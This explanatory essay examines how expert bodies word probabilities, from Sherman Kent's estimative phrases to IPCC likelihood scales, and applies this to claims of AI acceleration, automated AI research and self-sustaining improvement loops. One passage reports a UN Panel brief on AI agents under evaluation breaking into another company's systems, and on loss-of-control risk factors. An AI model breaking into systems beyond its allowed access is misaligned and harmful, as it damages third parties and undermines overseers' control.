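# Wording probabilities in expert assessments of AI acceleration: calibrated language and the pull toward caution

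## Why expert bodies put probabilities into words

Governments often have to make decisions with incomplete evidence, and they ask groups of experts how probable an outcome is. An assessment body is a group of this kind that reviews existing evidence for governments and publishes findings its members have agreed on. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and artificial intelligence now has two international bodies of the same general kind. Assessment bodies usually express probability in words rather than percentages. The IPCC uses calibrated language, which consists of words for probability or certainty that are defined in advance in a published table ("likely" means 66–100%). Without a table, each author and reader interprets the words in their own way, and an episode from American intelligence shows how much those interpretations can differ.

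In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment for senior officials, that called an invasion of Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had worked over the text. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered that he personally had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow Board members, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had meant. Their answers were spread from about four to one against an attack to four to one in favor.

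The Board had failed to communicate with its readers, but Kent was more troubled to find that its members had also failed to communicate with each other. Because the phrase was vague, members who disagreed had signed the same sentence without noticing. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered whether five months of agreed judgments had contained any real agreement.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a table. They first took eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but dropped that version because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and divided them into five bands.

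| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The bands are wide enough to use, though none covers 12% to 20%. Kent left "possible" out of the table. He reserved it for things that are neither certain nor impossible and to which the estimator cannot assign odds, and he forbade putting any adjective in front of it, which rules out "serious possibility". *On the Accuracy*, a later CIA article about whether the estimates had turned out right, follows him in not treating "possible" as a judgment of probability.

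Some of Kent's colleagues pinned the table to their walls, a good many laughed, and he gave up the idea of printing it in the back of every estimate. He called his opponents "poets", and some of their objections were good. They thought that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however hard the writer works at it. Kent admitted this and deplored it. He had also noticed that if a writer believes something important has a 30% chance of being true, calling it "improbable" will probably sound more negative than the writer intends.

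Expert bodies put probabilities into words partly because the evidence is often too rough for a figure, as Kent found with his eleven phrases. Kent also thought that estimators choose expressions that sound definite but relieve them of responsibility, and that their customers make this worse by refusing to accept "impossible to estimate" as an answer. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on the IPCC, describes how uncertainty language gives climate scientists room to hedge, but also lets them report something useful on questions where agreement on a plain statement of fact might take decades.

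### What odds mean when an event happens once

A 65% probability of an invasion in 1951 describes how strongly a person expects the invasion, given the evidence that person has. It cannot describe a frequency, as "one in six" does for a die, because nobody can rerun 1951 many times and count the invasions. Someone who gives an event a probability of 25% should be equally happy to win a prize if the event occurs or to win the same prize if a ball drawn blindly from a bag of 25 red and 75 white balls is red. Odds of *a* to *b* in favor of an event are equivalent to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

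Kent gave the example of a forecast that Fidel Castro was "unlikely" to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane before November 1965. He wanted readers to understand this as about a one in four chance that Castro would try. Calling it "almost certain" that Castro would not try would still have left a chance of up to 5%.

The invasion of Yugoslavia did not happen. One outcome can give only weak evidence about who judged better, and this one slightly favors the colleague who had said 20% over Kent, who had said 65%. The colleague had given peace a probability of 80% and Kent had given it 35%, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. The outcome does not prove Kent wrong, because an event with a 65% chance of happening fails to happen about a third of the time.

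A better test needs many judgments. It measures calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 65%, the event happens about 65% of the time. The observed share is noisy when there are few judgments. For *n* independent judgments at probability *p*, the share that come true has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 11 percentage points for 20 judgments at 65%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see 11 or 15 of the 20 come true instead of the expected 13. It therefore takes a long time to assess the calibration of a body that publishes only a handful of probabilities a year.

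It can also be hard to decide whether the predicted event happened. *On the Accuracy* asks how far past 500 the truth would have to lie before an estimate built around that figure should be called wrong. The phrase "serious possibility" is similarly vague about probability. Nobody can check it against outcomes, because the people who wrote it meant anything from 20% to 80%.

Calibrated language is easy to confuse with calibration. Calibrated language fixes what "likely" means, but a body could follow its table faithfully and still be badly calibrated, because the things it calls likely may happen more or less often than the table implies.

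### Who writes, who reviews and who approves

Staff drafted Kent's estimate from the agencies' contributions, about twenty specialists revised it with the Board presiding, and a committee of the intelligence agencies gave final approval. Modern assessments follow roughly the same sequence, differing mostly in who gives final approval.

At the IPCC, governments approve the wording of the part that most people read, the short Summary for Policymakers. Teams of scientists write the chapters. Outside experts comment on the first draft, then experts and governments comment on the second, together with a draft of the summary. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 review comments on its Sixth Assessment Report, and the authors must answer in writing every comment on the first and second drafts. Government delegates then meet and go through the summary line by line. According to a companion fact sheet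 from the IPCC (2024), they consult the scientists who drafted it, whose task is to make sure that any change stays consistent with the chapters. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without line-by-line discussion. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that the exercise is meant to make governments active participants and give them ownership of the content.

The delegates argue partly over words for certainty. *Uncertainty* recounts the 2021 online session, at which Saudi Arabia objected to "unequivocally" in a headline statement on human influence. The delegates compromised by naming the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system". Germany pushed for stronger wording, asking why the authors called it only "virtually certain" that land would go on warming more than the ocean surface instead of stating it as fact. The authors replied that natural variability can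 mask the warming for a while.

The writers of the *International AI Safety Report* jointly have full discretion over its content, and governments do not approve the text. Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for it. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had a writing team of more than 30. Subject experts read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to civil society groups and companies, including AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers took up comments "where appropriate". The founding principles, which the UK government published with *International Scientific Report on Advanced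 AI Safety* (2024), ask contributors to work toward consensus and allow the report to note dissenting views where differences remain.

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. More than 2,600 people had applied. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so the members both write and approve them. They produced their first report within about three months of their first meeting, through one three-day plenary and over 60 virtual meetings, and they present it as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report's content as a "broad consensus" and expects no member to endorse every point.

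This independence was contested. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel, and that richer countries strongly opposed any such link. The founding resolution also left open how the Panel would set its rules of procedure. The Panel gained speed, since it must report annually and can issue shorter briefs in between, while an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years.

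"Broad consensus" can mean several things. At the launch, Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the Panel with Bengio, said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and she called the result "the minimum we all agree on", according to the UN's automatic transcript. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects that the Panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, and that a general disclaimer obscures the disagreements. The objection has merit, because a reader who knows that some members reject some points, but not which points or by how much, is in much the same position as the State Department official in 1951.

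The two AI bodies also have people in common. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and at least two of the Panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, served as senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Agreement between the two is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies.

### Acceleration and the evidence dilemma

AI acceleration is an increase in the rate of AI progress, especially one caused by AI systems doing AI research. Progress can be measured in many ways, so a claim of acceleration has a definite meaning only with a stated measure.

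Kent distinguished uncertainty about facts that somebody already knows from uncertainty about things that people may not have decided yet. An analyst looking at photographs of an airfield may be 90% sure that it is a military one, and somebody knows whether it is. The owners may not yet have decided whether to lengthen the runway. Whether AI progress has already sped up on some measure is a question of the first kind, even if much of the evidence is inside companies. Whether it will speed up is largely a question of the second kind, since it depends partly on choices about money, chips and regulation that people have yet to make.

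Both AI bodies describe the difficulty this creates for governments as an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that governments that act too early may introduce useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI emphasizes the risk of waiting, warning that by the time the evidence exists it might be too late to use it. In both accounts, governments may need to act before there is proof, and experts can give them a probability at that stage.

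The size of that probability can settle a decision. Suppose a precaution costs a third of the damage it would prevent. Judged only by expected losses, it is worth buying if the probability of the damage is above one in three. An official who reads "serious possibility" as 20% would therefore turn down a precaution that an official who reads it as 65% would buy.

An assessment body can also decline to give odds. In September 2026 the UN Panel issued a brief about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the brief neither predicts a severe loss of human control nor treats that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. This position is defensible and close to Kent's "possible" with no modifier.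 It gives an official a reason to have a plan, but no basis for deciding how much to spend on it.

To state how probable AI acceleration is, an expert body must do three things. It must define what it is judging precisely enough that someone could later check whether it happened. It must word the judgment so that readers infer roughly the probability it intended. And it must ensure that its own process, from first draft to final approval, does not bias that probability upward or downward.

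## Defining the claim: what AI assessments say about acceleration

Bengio and colleagues write in the executive summary of their 2026 report that between now and 2030 it is "plausible" that AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically", for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. No outcome could prove this sentence wrong, because progress has to get slower, stay the same or get faster. The first edition, from January 2025, was just as open, reporting that experts variously supported the possibility of slow, rapid and extremely rapid advances. The 2026 report adds that developments since then have been largely consistent with the rapid trajectories in the first edition, but this doesn't establish whether progress kept the same pace or sped up over the past year.

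### Four scenarios without odds

The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues takes its picture of 2030 from an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. That analysis, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), sets out four scenarios, which the report includes in shorter form.

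| Scenario | What leading AI systems can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, unreliably and with much human support | Passenger aircraft speed, which leveled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
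| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, toward broad goals and with high autonomy | The cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to the four scenarios, and they have a reasonable case. The scenarios do not cover every possibility, and one future can pass through several of them, for example, with fast progress until 2027 and then a plateau. The experts they consulted also disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions.

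Even so, the OECD team did ask experts what level of performance they expected in 2030, and the answers matched "slows" and "continues". Some experts also found the "accelerates" level plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would match people even over decades. The scenario pages in Bengio and colleagues' report omit these expectations, so a reader who sees the four scenarios side by side could easily assume they are equally likely. The OECD team could not have reported odds from its interviews either, because none of the eight questions it lists asks for a probability.

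The scenarios are also not independent support for the *International AI Safety Report*, which includes them. Seven of the nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed have a role in the report: Bengio and six of his senior advisers.

The OECD paper uses "plausible" in a fairly clear sense. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of the four scenarios, and conclude that all four are plausible. The word therefore means "we cannot rule this out", which is close to Kent's "possible". This is a weak claim, which an event with a 5% chance could satisfy as well as one with a 60% chance.

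### When steady progress looks like acceleration

The difference between "continues" and "accelerates" is easy to miss because progress in AI is often exponential. Let *C*(*t*) be a measure of capability at time *t*, with growth rate *g* = (1/*C*) × d*C*/d*t*. In steady exponential progress *g* is constant, and acceleration in the strict sense means that *g* itself rises.

One common measure of AI progress is the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Bengio and colleagues put this length at about 30 minutes for an 80% success rate, with a doubling roughly every seven months over six years. At that constant rate, the task length grows by about 70 minutes in the next year and by about 225 minutes in the year after. The trend curves upward when plotted in minutes, but it is a straight line with no acceleration when plotted in doublings.

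For "accelerates", Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before. Their evidence ends in October 2025, 56 months before June 2030. A fixed doubling time of seven months would allow eight doublings in that period, or a 256-fold increase. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same period allows about 15 doublings, or roughly a 40,000-fold increase. The rule cannot hold forever, since it implies infinitely many doublings within 70 months. But unlike the executive summary's "dramatically", it specifies a measure and a size for the acceleration.

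### The 20%, the 8% and the 18%

Later in their report, Bengio and colleagues do give probabilities. They cite an August 2025 pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Forecasters in the study judged whether six years of AI progress (2018–2024) could be compressed into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

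The question forecasters answered was narrower than its summary. They gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least the same factor as it did between the beginning of 2018 and the beginning of 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

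The question is whether six years of growth in effective compute could happen in two, which is a very high bar. Suppose that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, roughly the rate implied by the fivefold annual rise in training compute and threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency in Bengio and colleagues' report. It would then grow by a factor of 225 in two ordinary years and 15⁶, or about 11 million, in six. Both groups of forecasters thought a large acceleration in physical computing power unlikely. If computing power kept growing only fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 675-fold a year, instead of threefold, to reach the six-year total in two years.

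A doubling of the pace of AI progress would count as a "no" under this question, but an official who reads "20%" in a passage about acceleration may take it for the chance that progress speeds up at all. The question also doesn't specify a cause. METR presents the event as a result of automated AI research, but a large enough burst of spending on chips would count as a "yes" too.

The sample was small, with eight experts and ten superforecasters. METR chose the experts for their experience in technical research or AI forecasting, and one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. METR warns that they do not represent AI experts in general, that some participants seem to have understood the concepts differently, and that answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. With eight people, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing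 their answer can move it. The direction of the gap between the groups is less surprising, because another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, found that the two groups mostly agreed but that experts tended to predict more progress where they differed.

Bengio and colleagues write that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This third figure needs the most care because it describes only the superforecasters, whose estimate rose from 8%. The experts' estimate went from 20% to 20.5%. The condition therefore removed most of the disagreement between the two groups, almost entirely by raising the lower estimate.

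These numbers also contain some information about how likely the groups thought the condition was. A probability must be at least as large as the part of it that runs through the condition:

P(acceleration) ≥ P(acceleration | condition) × P(condition)

A single forecaster who gives an outcome an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance if a condition is met can give the condition a probability of at most 8/18, or 44%. A forecaster who answers 20% and 20.5% either expects the condition to be met or thinks it hardly affects the outcome. Group medians need not obey this limit exactly, but it shows why an assessment body ought to ask next how likely the condition is.

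METR describes the threefold acceleration as "plausible but unlikely", using "plausible" for an event with a probability of 8% to 20%. Hobbs and colleagues use the same word for all four of their scenarios, including the two that their experts mostly expected. Readers who see the word in both places have no reason to suspect that it is used differently.

The figures also date from August 2025, and forecasters in December 2026 have a good deal of evidence that nobody had then. The last two-year period the question covers is about to begin, since it must start by January 1, 2027 to end before 2029. An assessment body that quotes the 20% today should include its date.

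### The UN Panel and AI100

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses stronger language about the present. In the executive summary of its July 2026 report, it describes progress in a range of capabilities as rapid and "in some areas accelerating". A few pages later it writes that "empirical measurements show accelerating AI capabilities", without limiting the claim to some areas. It also finds that adoption has accelerated, which concerns how many people use AI rather than what AI can do. A government official could take any of these three claims as the panel's main message about acceleration.

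The Panel gives one figure that could support the claim about capabilities, from a study in which the length of certain software tasks doubled every four to seven months. A seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3-fold a year, and a four-month doubling time means eightfold. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, progress accelerated on this measure. If four to seven months is instead the range of uncertainty around one constant rate, there may have been no acceleration. It is unclear from the summary which reading is right.

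Stanford University's AI100, a long-running study of AI, published its third report in November 2026. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, described the report as finding that AI has "outrun both expectations and governance". On the same day, Constantin (2026) wrote in The Next Web that the report finds scaling, or improving models by making them bigger, is hitting limits. The two descriptions can both be accurate, because AI can be ahead of what people expected some years ago while one of the methods that got it there is yielding less. But readers would probably infer from the first that progress is speeding up and from the second that it is slowing down, although neither describes the growth rate of a stated measure.

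### Faster gains on benchmarks

People who say AI progress is accelerating may be making any of at least four claims, and evidence on each has appeared in 2026. The most familiar claim is that scores on ability tests are rising faster than before.

Hobbs and colleagues find that AI progress appears to have accelerated over the past decade, based on AI systems mastering new benchmarks more and more quickly. That is real evidence, but researchers design each new benchmark with current models in mind, so the time systems take to master it depends partly on how much harder they made it than those models could handle.

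The most direct estimate for 2026 covers only Anthropic. METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, had access to internal data and estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The whole range is above 1, so METR is fairly confident that progress has sped up but much less confident about how much.

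The qualifier "well-specified" is important because much real work is not well specified. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

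Naam makes a strong case that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in messy work. But a measure can greatly overstate capability at every date and still give the right growth rate. The better evidence on acceleration is his finding that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. However, four months is a short period, and the forecasts were extremely steep, so progress can fall short of AI 2027 and still be faster than it was in 2024.

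### Faster falls in training loss

A language model learns by predicting text, and its training loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as computing power increases. A standard form of this scaling law is

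*L* = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is now the computing power used in training, *L*₀ is the loss that no amount of computing power removes, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, and the yearly drops get smaller. With a shrinkage of 8% a year, the drop in the tenth year is less than half the drop in the first. Under the standard law, then, even healthy progress looks like a slowdown on this measure.

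OpenAI published its own record of pretraining loss on November 22, 2026, twelve days after AI100's report. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (2026) calculated from this record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The scaling law would suggest a slowdown, and an acceleration this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that scaling has reached its limit.

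This does not mean that AI systems became useful seven times faster. Bengio and colleagues point out that scaling laws predict technical quantities, and that real-world performance and economic returns may not follow them smoothly. They mention GPT-4.5, which improved as the laws predicted but which OpenAI still discontinued. Loss in this first phase of training also does not reflect the improvements that developers make afterwards, so the METR pilot study avoided using it as a measure. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The figure alone also cannot show whether larger training runs, better data, human ideas or AI researchers produced the fall.

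### More productive researchers

The third claim is that AI makes researchers and engineers at AI companies more productive. The evidence that Hobbs and colleagues had in 2025 was mixed. One randomized trial found that AI coding assistants did not make expert software engineers more productive in their own area of expertise, but other studies found gains.

Even a large gain in productivity need not speed up AI progress by much. Suppose that a fraction *s* of the work of improving a model can go *k* times faster with AI, and the rest takes as long as before. If the steps follow one another, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

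1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI makes half of the work on a project ten times faster, the project goes 1.8 times faster. Even if AI makes that half instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Experiments that have to wait for chips are an obvious candidate for the slow part. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers often need a long time to learn whether a new method worked, and Hobbs and colleagues add that good ideas may become harder to find.

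Google DeepMind's experience in October 2026 is consistent with this. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of the company's production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The finding may already be out of date, or may depend on who describes it. The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, had told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

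METR came to a different view about Anthropic, guessing that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration there, according to Lifland and colleagues. Lifland and colleagues translate this into progress 1.7 times as fast because of AI. Splitting the doubling multiplicatively gives this figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Applying the same share to the ends of METR's range gives about 1.2 to 2.4. The share is itself a guess, so the true range should be wider.

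The two companies' results do not contradict each other, since the companies may differ in how they use AI, how they measure progress, or how much computing power their researchers have for experiments. An assessment body could reasonably report that AI had sped up progress at one leading company by October 2026 and that another had seen no such effect, but it would have much less basis for a claim about "AI progress" as a whole.

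### A loop that sustains itself

The most consequential claim is that AI improves AI research, the research produces better AI, and each round goes faster than the last. Bengio and colleagues are describing this feedback when they write that decades of progress could happen in years. They also write that empirical understanding of it is minimal.

The research group Forethought estimates a one-time speed-up separately from a self-sustaining loop. It expects that full automation of AI research would at first make AI software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It gives a probability of about 60% that the pace would keep rising after this initial jump, at least for a while.

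The second estimate depends on the returns to research, *r*. In a simple model, *r* is the number of times software quality, *S*, doubles when the total research effort so far, *R*, doubles, so *S* = *R*^*r*. If AI does all the research, better software means more research per month, and *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*. The percentage growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *R*^(*r* − 1). When *r* is above 1, this growth rate rises as research accumulates, and the loop accelerates. When *r* is exactly 1, progress is exponential. When *r* is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the research.

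Forethought's range for *r* runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so it includes both futures where progress speeds up and futures where it slows down. In this model, each doubling of software quality takes about 11% less time than the previous one if *r* is 1.2, and almost three times as long if *r* is 0.4.

None of the 2026 findings shows that such a loop has started. A company whose progress has doubled in speed because of AI might be at the start of a loop with *r* above 1, or might have had a one-time boost. Telling these apart would require measuring the speed-up several times to see whether it keeps growing without matching growth in staff, chips and money. Lifland and colleagues read the METR estimate as a sign that the process is well under way. They now all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate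 slowdown. That forecast depends on a model of what happens next as well as on the measurement, and both are uncertain.

### Observed or expected

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes the speed-up or expects it. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

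This is a sensible design for a safety policy, because precautions take time to prepare. But "Anthropic has met its acceleration threshold" is very easy to misread as a report of something that has happened. In terms of Kent's airfield example, the company has made a judgment about a runway that nobody has lengthened yet, and a hurried reader may think it has a photograph of the longer runway.

Five days before the filing, METR estimated that progress had already doubled. This estimate and the forecast can both be right, for example if the threshold requires a larger speed-up than METR found. An assessment body that cites both should still put them in separate sentences, since METR's is an estimate about October 2026 and the other is a forecast.

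### A test for any claim

Before anyone can assign a probability to a claim of acceleration, the claim must specify what is being measured, which earlier period is the baseline, how large the change must be, whether it must have a particular cause, the date by which it must happen, and who decides whether it happened.

| | Bengio and colleagues: "accelerate dramatically" | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: "in some areas accelerating" | METR's 2025 pilot question | METR's November 2026 estimate |
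|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Progress in capabilities | A range of capabilities | Effective compute | Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks |
| Baseline | "Current rates" | None given | 2018 to 2024 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Size | "Dramatically" | None given | At least threefold | About twofold; 1.3 to 3 unsurprising |
| Cause | AI research by AI, as one example | Investment, new methods and data | Any | AI for perhaps 80% |
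| Date | By 2030 | Recent years | Any two years before 2029 | October 2026 |
| Who decides | Nobody named | Nobody named | A hypothetical expert panel | METR, from company data |

Whether progress has accelerated by a given factor can depend on the baseline alone. Suppose the doubling time on some measure was seven months in an early period and four months in a later one, making progress 1.75 times as fast in the later period. If the pace now doubles, it is twice as fast as in the later period and 3.5 times as fast as in the early one. A forecaster could truthfully report either that a threefold acceleration has occurred or that it has not, depending on which period is the baseline. METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic does not show that the pilot study's threefold event is two-thirds of the way to happening, because the two use different baselines and different measures.

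The cause of a speed-up matters because it affects how governments would respond. If progress speeds up because companies buy more chips, it will probably slow when the money runs out, but it may not slow if AI is doing the research. A claim that doesn't specify the cause is easier to check but less useful to an official who needs to know whether the speed-up will last.

The last question is the hardest to answer with public information. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and that most of it comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR had unusually good access at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. As a result, outsiders cannot fully check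 METR's conclusion.

Even the pilot study, which did well on the other questions, uses a measure that depends on a hypothetical panel of experts comparing the economic value of old and new models. Unless somebody convenes that panel or agrees on a substitute, nobody will be able to establish in 2029 whether the 20% or the 8% was closer to the truth.

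## Choosing the terms: how the IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales work

Once an assessment body has defined AI acceleration precisely enough to check, it has to decide how probable acceleration is and which words to use for that probability. The IPCC has some of the most detailed public rules for choosing the words. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. The likelihood scale matches terms to ranges of probability, while the confidence scale describes how well supported a finding is, without using numbers.

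The likelihood scale has seven main terms. The three marked with an asterisk are additional terms that the previous assessment used occasionally, and authors may still use them where they fit.

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | Above 50%, up to 100% |
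| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, so an outcome with a 65% probability can still be called "likely". When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give a range such as 90–95%, or a full probability distribution, instead of a term. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state the finding as fact. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, because the phrase means that the probability is somewhere near the middle, and a team with no idea of the probability cannot support that either.

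### "Likely" includes "very likely"

Unlike Kent's five bands, which did not overlap, most of the IPCC's ranges are nested. An outcome with a probability of 97% counts as extremely likely, very likely, likely and more likely than not. "Likely" therefore means "at least about two in three", with no upper limit.

The IPCC's term "likely" suits evidence that gives only a lower bound. Authors who are sure that a probability is above 66%, but cannot say whether it is 70% or 95%, can correctly write "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information. A reader may reasonably infer that a team that wrote "likely" could not support "very likely", but the likelihood table does not guarantee this.

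Nesting also makes excess caution hard to detect. Suppose a body calls 40 outcomes "likely" and 38 of them happen. That 95% rate is consistent with the definition of "likely" as 66–100%, even though many of those outcomes probably deserved a stronger term. Overconfidence would be much easier to detect, since a record of only 20 out of 40 would be hard to reconcile with the definition.

### Evidence, agreement and five levels of confidence

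Before choosing a term from either scale, an author team rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team also rates agreement across the scientific community as low, medium or high, and may have to rate it low even when the team's own members all agree. The team explains both ratings in the chapter so that readers can trace the reasoning back to the studies. The IPCC calls this explanation a traceable account.

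The two ratings form a grid with nine cells, and Mastrandrea and colleagues give rules for six of them.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
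| Low agreement | Evidence and agreement terms only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

Where authors cannot assign confidence, they report the evidence and agreement ratings instead, for example "limited evidence, high agreement". The middle cell of the grid is among those with no specific rule, but authors were later advised to assign confidence there too whenever they could.

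Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises as evidence becomes more robust and agreement increases, but no formula sets the level, so two teams can rate the evidence and agreement the same way and choose different confidence levels.

The IPCC's previous guidance, from 2005, put numbers on confidence, so "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance. *Annex A*, which compares the old and new rules, explains why the IPCC dropped the numbers. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC in 2010, recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The objection was sensible, because nobody could check a claim like "there is an 8 in 10 chance that AI progress will accelerate dramatically," even though it looks precise.

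### From a poorly understood variable to a full distribution

Mastrandrea and colleagues describe six situations, lettered A to F, and the wording that suits each. The examples below illustrate all six using equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in surface temperature if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles from its pre-industrial level. Their wording is invented, except for the range at E, which comes from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report.

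| Step | What authors know | How they could word it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The processes are poorly understood | "The effect of doubling is unclear (limited evidence, low agreement)" |
| B | The direction, but not the size | "Doubling would warm the surface (high confidence)" |
| C | The order of magnitude | "The warming would be a few degrees, not tenths of a degree (high confidence)" |
| D | A range | "The warming would be 2–5°C (medium confidence)", or a likelihood term if possible |
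| E | A probability for an event or range | "The warming is very likely to be 2–5°C" |
| F | A full probability distribution | A curve or a set of percentiles, with the method behind it |

Authors should go as far down this list as the evidence allows, and they must explain the basis for their judgment at every step. From D onward, they should also estimate how wrong their basic picture of the system could be, which experts tend to underestimate.

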